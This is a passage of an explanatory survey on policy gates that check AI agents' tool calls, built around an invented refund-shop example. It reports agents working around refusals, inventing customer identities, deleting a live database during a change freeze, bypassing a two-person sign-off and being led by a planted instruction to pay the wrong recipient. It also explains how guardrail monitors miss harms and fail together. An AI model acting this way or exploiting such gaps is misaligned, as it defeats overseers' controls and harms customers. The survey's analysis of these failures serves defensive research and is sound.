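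3. **The wrong order.** The approver can refuse the call, because the customer wrote A1182 and the call contains another number. A model with auto mode's inputs has both numbers in front of it. A person skimming the prompt might not compare them digit by digit.
4. **The false claim.** The approver will probably admit the call, since the message, the call and the diff all agree. A clerk who remembers the same customer reporting two other broken kettles might ask for a photograph, but that suspicion comes from outside the diff.

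## What agents do after an action is refused

An agent receives a refusal as the result of its tool call, so the model reads it before choosing the next action. Suppose the gate refuses a refund of 480 euros for a kettle on order A1182. The agent may stop, ask the customer or a clerk for help, correct the amount to 48 euros, or offer a replacement if the shop allows that. Because the refusal blocks only that one payment, the agent may also try to pay the 480 euros in a way the gate does not check.

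### Safe success and recovery

A benchmark that counts only completed tasks can reward an agent for breaking rules. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, therefore split success into two parts. They call one complete attempt at a task an episode. For episode i out of n, let Rᵢ be 1 if the agent reaches the right result and 0 if not. Let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent breaks at least one rule along the way and 0 if not. Then

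success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

unsafe success rate = success rate − safe success rate.

The recovery rate is the share of episodes with at least one refusal that still end in success:

recovery rate = P(R = 1 | at least one refusal).

In an invented example, the shop's agent handles 100 complaints and pays the right refund in 60. In 15 of those 60, it skips the identity check that the shop requires. Its success rate is 60%, with 45% safe success and 15% unsafe success. In 20 of the 100 complaints, the gate refuses at least one call. The agent still pays the right refund in eight of those 20, so the recovery rate is 40%. Some of those eight may be unsafe successes, because the formula counts both safe and unsafe ones.

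A recovery rate should also be compared with the success rate when no action is refused. The agent succeeds in 52 of the 80 complaints without a refusal, or 65%. If that rate were also 40%, a recovery rate of 40% would not suggest that refusals cause any difficulty.

### The Verifier Tax

Sah and colleagues tested three designs on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, using 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks:

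- **Tool-Calling** has no gate, and the model's calls run immediately.
- **Triad** has the model plan the next step, propose an action and then check it against general rules, such as confirming the customer's identity first.
- **Triad-Safety** works in the same way, but the checking prompt also contains the company's policy.

They ran each task three times per design with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, for a total of 2,970 episodes. This table gives safe success, with overall success in brackets:

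| Model and domain | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% (22.7%) | 0.7% (25.3%) | 0.0% (23.3%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% (21.2%) | 0.0% (20.0%) | 0.6% (21.5%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% (28.7%) | 5.3% (26.0%) | 4.7% (25.3%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% (4.9%) | 4.4% (5.5%) | 2.9% (5.5%) |

Sah and colleagues report that the gate intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. They measured recovery for GPT-OSS-20B at 21% in the airline tasks and near zero in retail. The gated designs also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an overhead the paper calls the verifier tax.

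Safe success was between 0% and 2.6% without a gate and never fell when Sah and colleagues added one, so these results do not show that gates make safe success less likely. The extra tokens cannot be attributed to the gate alone, because both gated designs also added a planning step.

The gate's weakness was that the same model proposed and checked each action, though under different prompts. If it misread the policy when proposing an action, it could easily make the same mistake when checking it.

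The results section defines the 94% figure as a share of proposed actions, but the introduction and conclusion present it as a share of episodes. The first reading fits the data better because the figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B's retail tasks, where neither gated design had more than 188 interventions in its 345 episodes.

The evidence on recovery is also limited, because the near-zero figure for retail comes from three safety refusals, none of which led to success. Across all gated episodes, agents succeeded in 18.7% of those with a refusal and no tool error, compared with 21.3% of those with neither. Most of the low recovery therefore reflects how often these agents failed even without a refusal or tool error. Success fell to 7.7% in episodes with both a refusal and a tool error.

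After three refusals in a row, the system accepted the agent's last proposal. This happened in 28 of the 1,980 gated episodes, and only one of those succeeded. Counting that episode as a failure barely changed the results. In a live shop, however, the same rule would let through calls that the gate had refused three times.

### The survey's explanation

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax "Very Low", the lowest of four levels, which means the true figures are likely to differ substantially from those reported. They lowered the rating because of the study's limitations, its narrow domain and the lack of a second study. They gave the same rating to seven of the nine main claims in their survey.

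Their survey attributes the low safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after a refusal, mainly by inventing customer identities. Sah and colleagues did find invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. But their main example comes from the design without a gate, so no refusal prompted the agent's behavior. A customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for a made-up name and postcode, and the tool returned an account.

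The checking prompt required the model to approve every search for a customer's identity, although the survey also describes a gate that blocks one invented identity after another. This may also explain how a gate could intercept 94% of non-compliant actions while nearly every episode contained a violation, since the 94% probably excludes these searches.

The paper therefore shows that the agents often broke a rule the gate did not enforce, but not that refusals caused them to break it.

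### Gates that raised task success

In other studies, gates such as the four airline gates of Reddy and colleagues and the Soteria system of He and colleagues helped agents complete their tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested FORGE, a gate that applies its rules as a program, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success on τ²-bench rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks. The median running time increased by less than 7% and the average cost by less than 4%.

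On AgentDojo, the same system reduced completion of harmless tasks from 83.7% to 62.5% and successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. Whether a gate helps or hinders seems to depend on the reason it returns with a refusal, whether a permitted alternative exists, how strong the model is and how accurate the refusals are.

### The reason for the refusal

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of telling an agent why its call was refused. Five Qwen models ran on τ²-bench without a gate, with a gate that reported only that the call had not run, and with a gate that also returned the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

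| | No gate | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |

The bare refusal significantly lowered task success compared with no gate. The loss with the rule and hint was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in task success between the two kinds of refusal. The rule and hint did significantly improve recovery, meaning that the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the refused action. A low recovery rate is partly desirable, because some refused actions should never happen.

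Reddy and colleagues note that their gates also returned a reason, so their gains may come partly from that reason and not just from blocking the action.

The explanation given with a refusal matters most when the agent cannot work out the remedy itself. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) studied tool errors, which resemble refusals. When the fault was in the agent's own call, such as a wrong unit or a missing field, no wording changed recovery by more than four percentage points compared with a generic notice. When a permission was missing, agents that were told only the cause gave up in at least 89% of trials. Recovery rose to 53% when the message named the login tool, compared with 28% when it made a general request to re-authorise.

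Bad advice in an error message can leave an agent less likely to recover than no advice would. When researchers used a model to remove an unsuitable terminal command from the message, recovery rose by 37.5 points on average.

### A permitted way forward

Even a clear reason for a refusal cannot help an agent if no permitted action would complete the task. Sankar and colleagues also tested their gate on DTap, a benchmark of prompt injections, allowing agents to read records but not change them. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, agents completed about 75% of those tasks with or without the gate. Across all domains, completion fell from 53.1% to 12.5% with the gate, largely because many tasks required changes that it would always refuse.

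Some gates include the next step in the refusal. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to book a train without first checking the distance, which company rules require. The refusal message contains the rule and the exact call that checks the distance. With this system, the share of airline tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five runs rose from 34% to 61%. The system also reminds the agent of unfinished steps and stops it from ending the task early, so the refusals do not account for the whole gain.

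After a refusal, Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps of its plan. Agent-C, which Dantas and colleagues cover in their survey, replaces the forbidden call with a compliant one. Agent-C raised GPT-5's task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Model strength and gate precision

Stronger models seem to make better use of advice. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, the smallest model recovered from five refusals whether or not it received a reason. The largest recovered from three of 59 after a bare refusal and 10 of 58 when given the rule and hint. Anand and colleagues likewise found that written advice worked best with stronger agents and sometimes failed to help Llama 3.1. Adjusting that model's token probabilities as it wrote its calls worked better, raising its scores from about 5–20% to 30–60%.

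*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a refusal that named the missing fields but did not help the models correct the call. One model sent the same faulty call four times, and another tried four different faulty forms.

Dantas and colleagues suggest that refusals may be rare in a model's training data, leaving the model less prepared to continue after one. If the model's chance of a mistake at each step is ε, mistakes over T steps might then grow in proportion to εT² instead of εT, so doubling the length of a task could quadruple the mistakes. None of the studies they reviewed tested this idea.

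When a gate wrongly refuses the right action, the agent can only change it for the worse or give up. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with Reddy and colleagues' gates than without them on three tasks where the gates fired. A weaker agent in the same study failed one airline task in all five attempts because it kept repeating refused actions instead of finding a compliant plan.

### Persistence and circumvention

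A second attempt is not suspicious in itself. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to return $1,500 to Bob, but a planted instruction leads the agent to propose paying Eve. The gate refuses and reports that the recipient does not match the request. The agent then proposes paying Bob with the same payment tool, and the gate allows it.

After a refusal, an agent circumvents the rule if it keeps pursuing the forbidden effect by other means. If the shop requires an inspection before a refund, the agent can meet the requirement by asking the customer to return the kettle, but not by seeking the same payment through a route that the rule's author forgot to cover, even if no gate blocks it. Anthropic's October 2026 report on Claude's actions on real websites includes cases in which the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

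A gate that checks each call separately may be unable to tell whether an agent is correcting a refused action or trying to get around the refusal. It helps to record each refusal along with the effect the action was meant to have. For example, after refusing a refund on A1182, the shop could require a clerk to approve any other payment to that customer during the conversation.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

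A useful refusal states that the action did not take effect, which rule blocked it, and what the agent can do next. In the four refund cases, assuming that the shop's gates compare the item with the order and require an inspection, the messages could be:

| Refused call | Useful message | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Forty-eight" in words | The amount must be a number in euros | Resend the call with 48 |
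| 480 euros | The amount exceeds the order price, so check the order and the request | Correct the amount |
| The wrong order | The order does not contain the item in the complaint | Find the right order or ask the customer |
| The false claim | The order has no inspection record | Ask the customer to return the kettle |

The second message deliberately doesn't tell the agent to use the highest permitted amount. Suppose the shop owes a partial refund of 24 euros and the agent asks for 240. If the refusal suggests the maximum of 48, the agent may request that amount and the gate will allow it, even though it is twice what the shop owes.

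A program can sometimes suggest a safer correction. Sankar and colleagues built a search that changes a refused call, uses preset rules to check that the change preserves the user's intent, and proves that the policy allows the result. It repaired 88 of 252 refusals caused by wrong arguments, and 64 of those repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search only on recorded episodes, so they have not shown that it would help a working agent.

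The message should also present stopping as an acceptable outcome. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses a prompt that lets the agent either decline the user's request or revise the action. The gate checks any revised action again, which is essential because an agent with the wrong goal can also use a detailed reason to work out what to change.

### Retry limits and hand-over

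Repeated attempts give an imperfect gate more chances to make a mistake. If a gate misses 10% of harmful calls and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one harmful call gets through is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. A program usually returns the same result for an identical call in the same state, but a model acting as the gate may not.

A low limit on retries need not reduce success much. In the study by Sah and colleagues, more than 95% of refusal streaks ended after one refusal. When there were three refusals in a row, all three had the same reason, so further attempts would probably not have helped. *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, also allows a fixed number of retries, with brief feedback after each refusal.

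When the agent reaches the limit, the action should remain blocked. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a gate that then alerts a person and forwards the full history of the interaction, including every refusal message. For the shop, that history should begin with a short summary of the customer's request, the refused call, the rule that blocked it and anything that has already taken effect. Otherwise, a clerk might not notice that the agent has already sent a replacement kettle, and might refund the first one as well.

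Handing a task over to a person can be the right result. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline tasks, a customer insisted that a booking was only ten hours old, but the record showed more than 24. The gate refused the cancellation and refund. The agent explained the rule and eventually transferred the customer to a person, which the benchmark counted as a success. But if the transfer results from a wrong refusal, the customer waits for something the agent should have been able to do. The shop should therefore count hand-overs separately and check how many were necessary.

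## Which harms the gates catch and which they miss

What an agent does after a refusal matters only if the gate refused in the first place, and many harmful actions never meet a refusal. For a gate to stop a harmful action, four conditions have to hold:

1. **Passage.** The action goes through the gate. A gate on the refund tool does nothing about a script that calls the payment service directly.
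2. **Evidence.** Something in the gate's inputs distinguishes the harmful action from a harmless one.
3. **Specification.** Someone has written down, in a rule, a contract or a judge's instructions, that this difference matters.
4. **Timing.** The gate reaches its verdict before the effect becomes irreversible.

Chen and colleagues, who built Cordon, state the evidence condition formally. Let H be the full history of a run and π(H) the part of it that the gate receives. If H is harmful, H′ is harmless and π(H) = π(H′), the gate cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, an honest customer and a lying one who send the same message about the same kettle produce two such histories. The shop's gate can pay both or refuse both, even if it uses a more capable model.

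A gate can also misclassify an action even when it has the relevant evidence. *OSGuard* tested guardrail models on 324 proposed actions from desktop tasks. People labelled each action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, using the same information the models received. The best guardrail, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched their labels on 79.9% of the actions. On the 58 actions from tasks with added hazards, such as extra files that the agent had to leave alone, no guardrail matched more than 57% of the labels. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

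### Nine classes of harm

Different harms take different information to detect. A gate can check a call's form from the call itself, but it needs the system's records to check the current state and the permission rules to check authorisation. Running a command on a copy shows its local effects, such as which files it deletes. Effects outside the system, such as another company's response to a request, usually become visible only after the real action.

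Other harms are harder to recognise because no single record is enough to identify them. Whether an action is harmful may depend on whether a claim is true or on what the user wanted. The harm may also come from a pattern across many permitted actions, or from an omission, which leaves no action to check. Or it may come from what the agent says, for instance if it tells a customer about a right of return that doesn't exist.

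These two tables show which gates can catch each class. Truth and intent have separate rows because the gates handled them differently in the refund cases, which appear in brackets.

| What the gate must know | Schema | Static analysis | Policy as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the call ("forty-eight") | Yes: the amount must be a number | Yes: the tool's contract requires a number | Yes: the rule cannot compare a word with a price |
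| Current state (480 euros) | No: it has no order record | Yes: the plan must take the amount from the record | Yes: it compares the amount with the price |
| Authorisation | No: it has no list of permissions | Partly: labels can keep data from the wrong recipient | Yes: it checks who is acting |
| Local effects | No: a valid command can do damage | Partly: the command may run unexamined files | Partly: it can ban a command but not work out its effects |
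| Outside effects | No: the call does not contain them | Partly: it can forbid the call but not predict the response | Partly: the same limit applies |
| The user's intent (the wrong order) | No: both order numbers have the same form | No: the plan handles a valid order correctly | No, unless the other order cost less |
| Truth of a claim (the false claim) | No: an honest call looks the same | No: the program contains no facts about the kettle | No, unless the shop records an inspection |
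| Pattern across actions | No: it checks one call at a time | Partly: it covers one plan | Partly: another program must keep the total |
| Omission | No: there is no call | Yes, if a rule requires the missing step | Partly: it can block later steps until the agent acts |
| Harm by words | No: almost any text is valid | Partly: it can trace secrets but not judge meaning | Partly: it can restrict recipients |

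| What the gate must know | Dry run | Staging | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the call ("forty-eight") | Yes: the preview returns an error | Yes, if the copied tool checks amounts | Often not: a person understands the words |
| Current state (480 euros) | Yes: the preview shows the amount | Yes, if the error occurs in testing | Yes, if the approver notices the extra zero |
| Authorisation | Partly: some previews check permissions | Partly: test accounts may have other permissions | Partly: the approver must know who agreed to what |
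| Local effects | Yes: a trial run shows the changes | Yes: the damage affects only the copy | Yes, if the diff is short enough to read |
| Outside effects | Partly: it can hold a request but not show the response | Partly: a substitute service may respond differently | Partly: the approver has to guess |
| The user's intent (the wrong order) | Yes, if the preview shows another product | Yes: testers know the right order | Yes, if the approver compares the numbers |
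| Truth of a claim (the false claim) | No: it shows the payment, not the kettle | No: tests add nothing about this kettle | Usually not: all the records agree |
| Pattern across actions | Partly: it must hold the whole task | Yes, if the pattern appears in testing | Partly: diffs leave out what the agent read |
| Omission | No: there is nothing to try | Yes: testers know what should happen | Partly: the approver must notice a gap |
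| Harm by words | Partly: it can hold the text for a reader | Partly: testers read only a sample | Yes, if the approver knows the facts |

The entries are judgments about what each gate can do when it works well, not measured rates.

### A disclosure made of permitted steps

Suppose the shop wants a courier to collect the broken kettle. The agent takes four steps, and a rule permits each one:

| Step | Rule |
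|---|---|
| Read the customer's address in order A1182 | The agent may read the current customer's orders |
| Read the complaint, which mentions a holiday until 18 August | The agent may read complaints |
| Send the courier the address | Couriers may receive addresses |
| Tell the courier that the customer is away until 18 August | Couriers may receive information about collection times |

Together, the two messages give the courier the address of a house that will be empty until 18 August, which neither reveals alone. Both pass a schema check and a policy that checks each call separately. An approver who reads only the last message may consider it helpful.

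A gate could catch the disclosure with a more detailed rule. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies private data in the arguments of tool calls. It counts a disclosure as a violation if the model had access to the data and put them into an argument when the policy did not allow it. Whether the policy allows a disclosure depends on the source of the data, the purpose, the recipient and the field. In the courier example, it would also have to depend on what the recipient already has. The gate could then keep a list of what each recipient has and refuse to disclose an absence to one that already has the address.

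The gate would still have to recognise when a message implies that someone is away. "Please come on or after 18 August" doesn't mention a holiday, but the courier may guess that there is one. To detect such indirect disclosure, *The Claws in Plain Sight* changes the private fact, keeps the task the same, and checks whether the tool-call argument changes too. A gate that checks a single run cannot make that comparison. Data-flow labels could block everything derived from the complaint, but then the agent couldn't arrange a suitable date. A reasonable compromise is a collection tool with a date field and no field for an explanation.

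A gate that checks only tool names has even less information. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, describes a run in which agents handled support tickets containing a social security number, a full card number and health information. The agents sent three notices to an outside compliance office. Two contained the agents' findings, and the third contained only the identifier of a draft with the same content. All three calls had the same tool name, so such a gate could not distinguish them. The agents should not have sent any of the notices, but a call can also be permitted while one of its arguments is forbidden.

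### Other harms made of permitted actions

Permitted steps can also add up to harm when no secret is involved. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe four ways in which every step of a workflow can pass its own check while the whole breaks a policy. Their examples are invented:

| Type | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | Three $90 purchases are each below a $100 limit, but together they exceed a daily cap of $250 | Keep a running total |
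| Threshold laundering | An insurance application with $210,000 of past losses passes a $250,000 limit, and a later document adds $75,000 | Repeat the check before committing |
| Authority creep | Three problems should send an application to a senior reviewer. It has four, but separate steps each explain one away until only one is left | Count the problems in the original evidence |
| Context collapse | Every summary is accurate, but the final reviewer sees only one of five important facts | Decide from the original documents |

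Kurady and colleagues argue that more accurate step-by-step checks cannot solve this problem. That is true of gates that receive only the current step, but a gate that keeps a running total can refuse the third purchase. The total has to cover all of a customer's accounts, since a customer with two accounts would otherwise get two limits.

Context collapse takes more effort to prevent. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that remaking a decision from the original documents can be almost as much work as doing the task without automation. If an earlier step deleted the evidence, no later check can recover it.

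### Code that passes every check and is wrong

Suppose a coding agent writes this function for full refunds:

```python
def refund_amount(order):
    return order.price
```

The price in the order record is the list price. A customer who bought the kettle with a 25% voucher paid 36 euros but would get 48 back.

The type check passes because the list price and the price paid are both amounts in euros. A prover can show that the refund never exceeds the price, which is the rule the shop wrote, and the Cedar policy admits the payment because it makes the same comparison. A preview shows a refund of 48 euros for a 48-euro kettle. Staging exposes the error only if a test order includes a voucher, and the reviewer of the diff sees one plausible line. If 20 of the shop's 200 monthly refunds are for kettles bought with such a voucher, the shop loses 240 euros a month with no error message.

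Every check may have worked as designed, but the shop wrote "no more than the price" when it meant "no more than the customer paid". A rule from the accounts department could catch the mistake by requiring that total refunds on an order never exceed the money received for it. That rule uses the payment service's records, and its author did not assume that the customer paid the full price.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error made by the agent of Lovable, a service that builds applications. The agent wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so the check blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. Nothing in the build or publishing process caught this. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. A test with one authorised and one unauthorised user would have revealed it.

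### Recorded incidents

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. To test the method, two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents. Their agreement on the kinds of failure was good, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In 453 of the incidents, a person took part at each step. The most common failure in this group, with 184 cases, was material of unclear origin, such as articles that ChatGPT invented and attributed to the *Guardian*. A gate that checks only tool calls misses harm contained in an answer the user reads.

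In the other 242, the agent did more of the work by itself. Several of these match the classes of harm above:

| Incident | Class | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes | Authorisation | A program that enforced the freeze |
| Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a two-person sign-off, and an AWS service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours | Authorisation | Separate permissions for the agent |
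| OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs when a journalist had asked it to find cheap ones | The user's intent | Approval before any purchase |
| An agent exploring a booking service removed another member from a waitlist and could not restore the place | Outside effects | A test copy of the service |
| A Claude agent running an office vending business gave away stock over three weeks until the business went broke | Pattern across actions | A limit on total losses |
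| Cursor's support agent told customers about a policy that did not exist | Harm by words | A reader who knew the real policy |

The remedies are guesses made in hindsight. In the Kiro case, Amazon already had a suitable sign-off check, but the agent's inherited access let it bypass that check.

None of the 12 kinds specifically covers an agent failing to do something it should. This may be because omissions rarely become news, even if they are common. For the same reason, the counts do not measure how often each failure happens in ordinary use.

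*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks from failures without an attacker. Its 487 public records include many vulnerabilities and demonstrations that harmed nobody. Among the records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 involved real harm, and 34 of those had no attacker.

This catalogue is weaker evidence than the study by Wang and colleagues. One person assigned or settled the labels, and they were reviewed by a second who could see the original labels, so there is no independent measure of agreement. The researchers' employer also sells security products for agents. For 390 of the records, the sources don't show how any safeguards performed, so we can't tell from the catalogue how often gates fail.

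### What the benchmarks test

Many tests cover only attacks. Kumar and colleagues point out that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark from 2024, use planted instructions.

Newer benchmarks include the agent's own mistakes. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents the full version of the benchmark used in the CAPER experiments. Its 716 tasks cover three sources of harm: planted instructions, risky choices by the agent, and requests that the project's files show to be dangerous. About a quarter of the tasks Wu and colleagues used to test CAPER involve the agent's own mistakes.

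SABER's eight harm categories all concern code, data, permissions or network activity. SABER therefore tests authorisation and local effects well, but has no category for false claims, omissions or harmful messages other than leaks. Even the best of 13 models had a harmful violation rate above 54%. That figure may be too high, because Wu and colleagues measured much less harm after correcting false positives in the scoring, though with a different model.

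*OSGuard* also has 45 complete tasks that the agent performs on a computer's screen, with no attacker involved. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser, and the agent should delete only those entries and keep the other history. The benchmark's six types of hazard include deletion, overly broad changes and unnecessary access to private content. A program can check for nearly all of these in the computer's final state.

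It is much harder to write such a program for a false claim or a misleading message. Benchmarks may therefore overstate how well gates work, because they concentrate on harms that leave clear evidence in files and settings.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that they disproportionately test risks imposed from outside. It also tested twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good result for one class of harm is therefore weak evidence about the others.

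### Layers and shared errors

Since every gate has gaps, builders often combine several. Suppose two gates each miss 10% of harmful calls, and a call runs only if both admit it. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful calls. If they fail on the same calls, they both miss 10%, and the extra gate adds nothing. For two gates with the same miss rate m, the general formula is

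joint miss rate = m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With m = 0.1, the joint miss rate is 1% plus ρ times 9%.

Gates that use the same model tend to have a high ρ, because they share the same training and are likely to misread a rule in the same way. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions. At that correlation, two gates that each miss 10% would jointly miss about 7%. By the paper's calculation, ten copies of the model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

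Using models from different developers may not help gates catch many more harms. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data and similar training methods may explain this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Forecasting questions are very different from dangerous commands, so these correlations are only a rough guide to how often models used as gates would make the same mistakes.

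*OSGuard* provides more direct evidence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 17 of the 45 tasks unsafely without a guardrail. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked each action, one of those 17 runs became safe and another ended early. The hazards that misled the agent mostly misled the guardrail too. The guardrail also stopped a run that had been safe without it.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may fail together because some questions are hard, rather than because the models share a flaw. The joint miss rate is the same either way, but the remedy is different. If a case is hard because the evidence is missing, replacing one of the models will not help.

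Two gates with the same specification can fail together even if neither uses a language model. In the voucher example, the plan verifier and the Cedar policy both compare the refund with the list price, so both admit every overpayment of this kind. A model that checks another model's interpretation of a vague rule can fail in a similar way. Kurady and colleagues note that if both models consider a problem immaterial, the checker finds no discrepancy.

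Layers that use different evidence are more promising. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) used the same model as two separate judges. One read the record of what the agent did and said, and the other inspected the files and other data the agent left behind. Both ran after the agent had acted, so they were not gates, but their errors can still be compared.

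Of 127 harmful outcomes, the judge with the record missed 51, the judge with the data missed 28, and 18 got past both. Independent errors would have produced about 11 joint misses, and complete overlap would have produced 28. Giving the judges different evidence therefore helped, even though their errors were not independent.

A single judge with both kinds of evidence missed more harm than the judge with only the data. It also investigated less, making about 13 tool calls per case on one benchmark, compared with 24. But using separate judges can increase false alarms, because either one can flag a harmless case. On 86 harmless cases, one judge flagged 6 and the other 14, so together they would have flagged between 14 and 20, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped.

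The shop would therefore gain little from asking another model to read the same complaint and call. The warehouse inspection would help more because it adds evidence the gates lack.

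## Can gates stand in for a trustworthy model?

The warehouse inspection would improve the shop's gates without changing the agent. If the shop kept adding evidence and rules in this way, it might eventually not matter what kind of model runs behind them. An unreliable model would then be as safe to use as a trustworthy one, which stays within the wishes of the people it works for even where nothing checks it. That conclusion needs five premises:

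1. The gate checks every consequential action.
2. The specification covers every unacceptable outcome.
3. The gate judges correctly from the information it has.
4. The gate's error rate does not rise because of how the agent behaves.
5. The agent stays useful behind the gate.

If all five hold, the shop need not trust the model's own dispositions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ambitious, three-part approach to getting safety guarantees from outside the AI model. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that an output meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

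For the customer who used a voucher to buy a 48-euro kettle for 36 euros, the world model would predict that a 48-euro refund leaves them 12 euros better off. If the specification forbids refunds above the amount paid, the verifier rejects the refund.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in an AI's safety, because testers may miss serious failures and conditions change after release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. In their approach, it doesn't matter how developers built the AI or whether anyone can interpret it, as long as the verifier can establish that its output is safe.

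Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI don't suggest abandoning other safety work, however. A later defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes the approach as a way to contain a powerful AI and still get useful work from it, not as a way to give it good goals. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a co-author of the original paper, argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

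Dalrymple and colleagues also grade specifications from Level 0, which means no specification, to Level 7, which captures everything people might want in every context. Ordinary-language rules that a model interprets are at Level 2. The shop's Cedar policy would be at Level 3, which covers handwritten formal rules about a few limited properties. The shop would need a specification far above Level 3 before it could ignore the dispositions of an agent with broad powers.

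### Checking every action

Builders can come close to checking every action if the agent has only one route to the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add proved statements to a library. A checker with a few hundred lines of code can verify each proof without anyone having to know why the AI wrote the proof.

Most agents also affect people in other ways. The shop's agent can mislead a customer in a chat message, or fail to answer a complaint, which leaves the gate nothing to check. Taking away its tools would not solve this, because people may act on what it writes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a user can turn an AI tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action as a series of robot commands and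 carrying out the answers in a simple loop.

The shop could hold every message for approval and alert a clerk when a complaint goes unanswered for a day. It could then check both messages and omissions, but someone would still have to define what counts as a misleading message.

### Specifying every harm

Supporters reply that a specification can list the states the system must never enter, without describing everything people value. Because the rules are explicit, outsiders can examine them, and an AI can search for harmful cases they allow.

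The specification can be even simpler if a reliable backup exists. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design with an advanced controller and a more cautious one. The gate checks only that the cautious controller could still return the system to safety, and hands over control before that becomes impossible. The shop could similarly hold each refund for a day and cap the total pending, so that a clerk could cancel bad ones that no rule had anticipated.

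Specifying safe behavior is harder when an action affects systems the specification's author knows nothing about. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* agrees that a program could come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but asks how anyone could specify that its ordinary requests won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The proof would need a description of that server, including the bug.

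Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law as a problem for measurable substitutes for harm, since a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a shop uses the number of complaints to measure how badly it treats customers, an agent that tries to minimise complaints could pay every claim, true or false.

Supporters accept some of these limits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. One commenter on that essay asks how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. The shop's agent talks to customers all day, so much of its work is outside the areas where supporters expect guarantees.

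### Judging correctly

A program can compare a refund with a recorded price without error, but there are other rules that no program can check perfectly. For a language model that can write any finite text, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. If no such algorithm exists, a program that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

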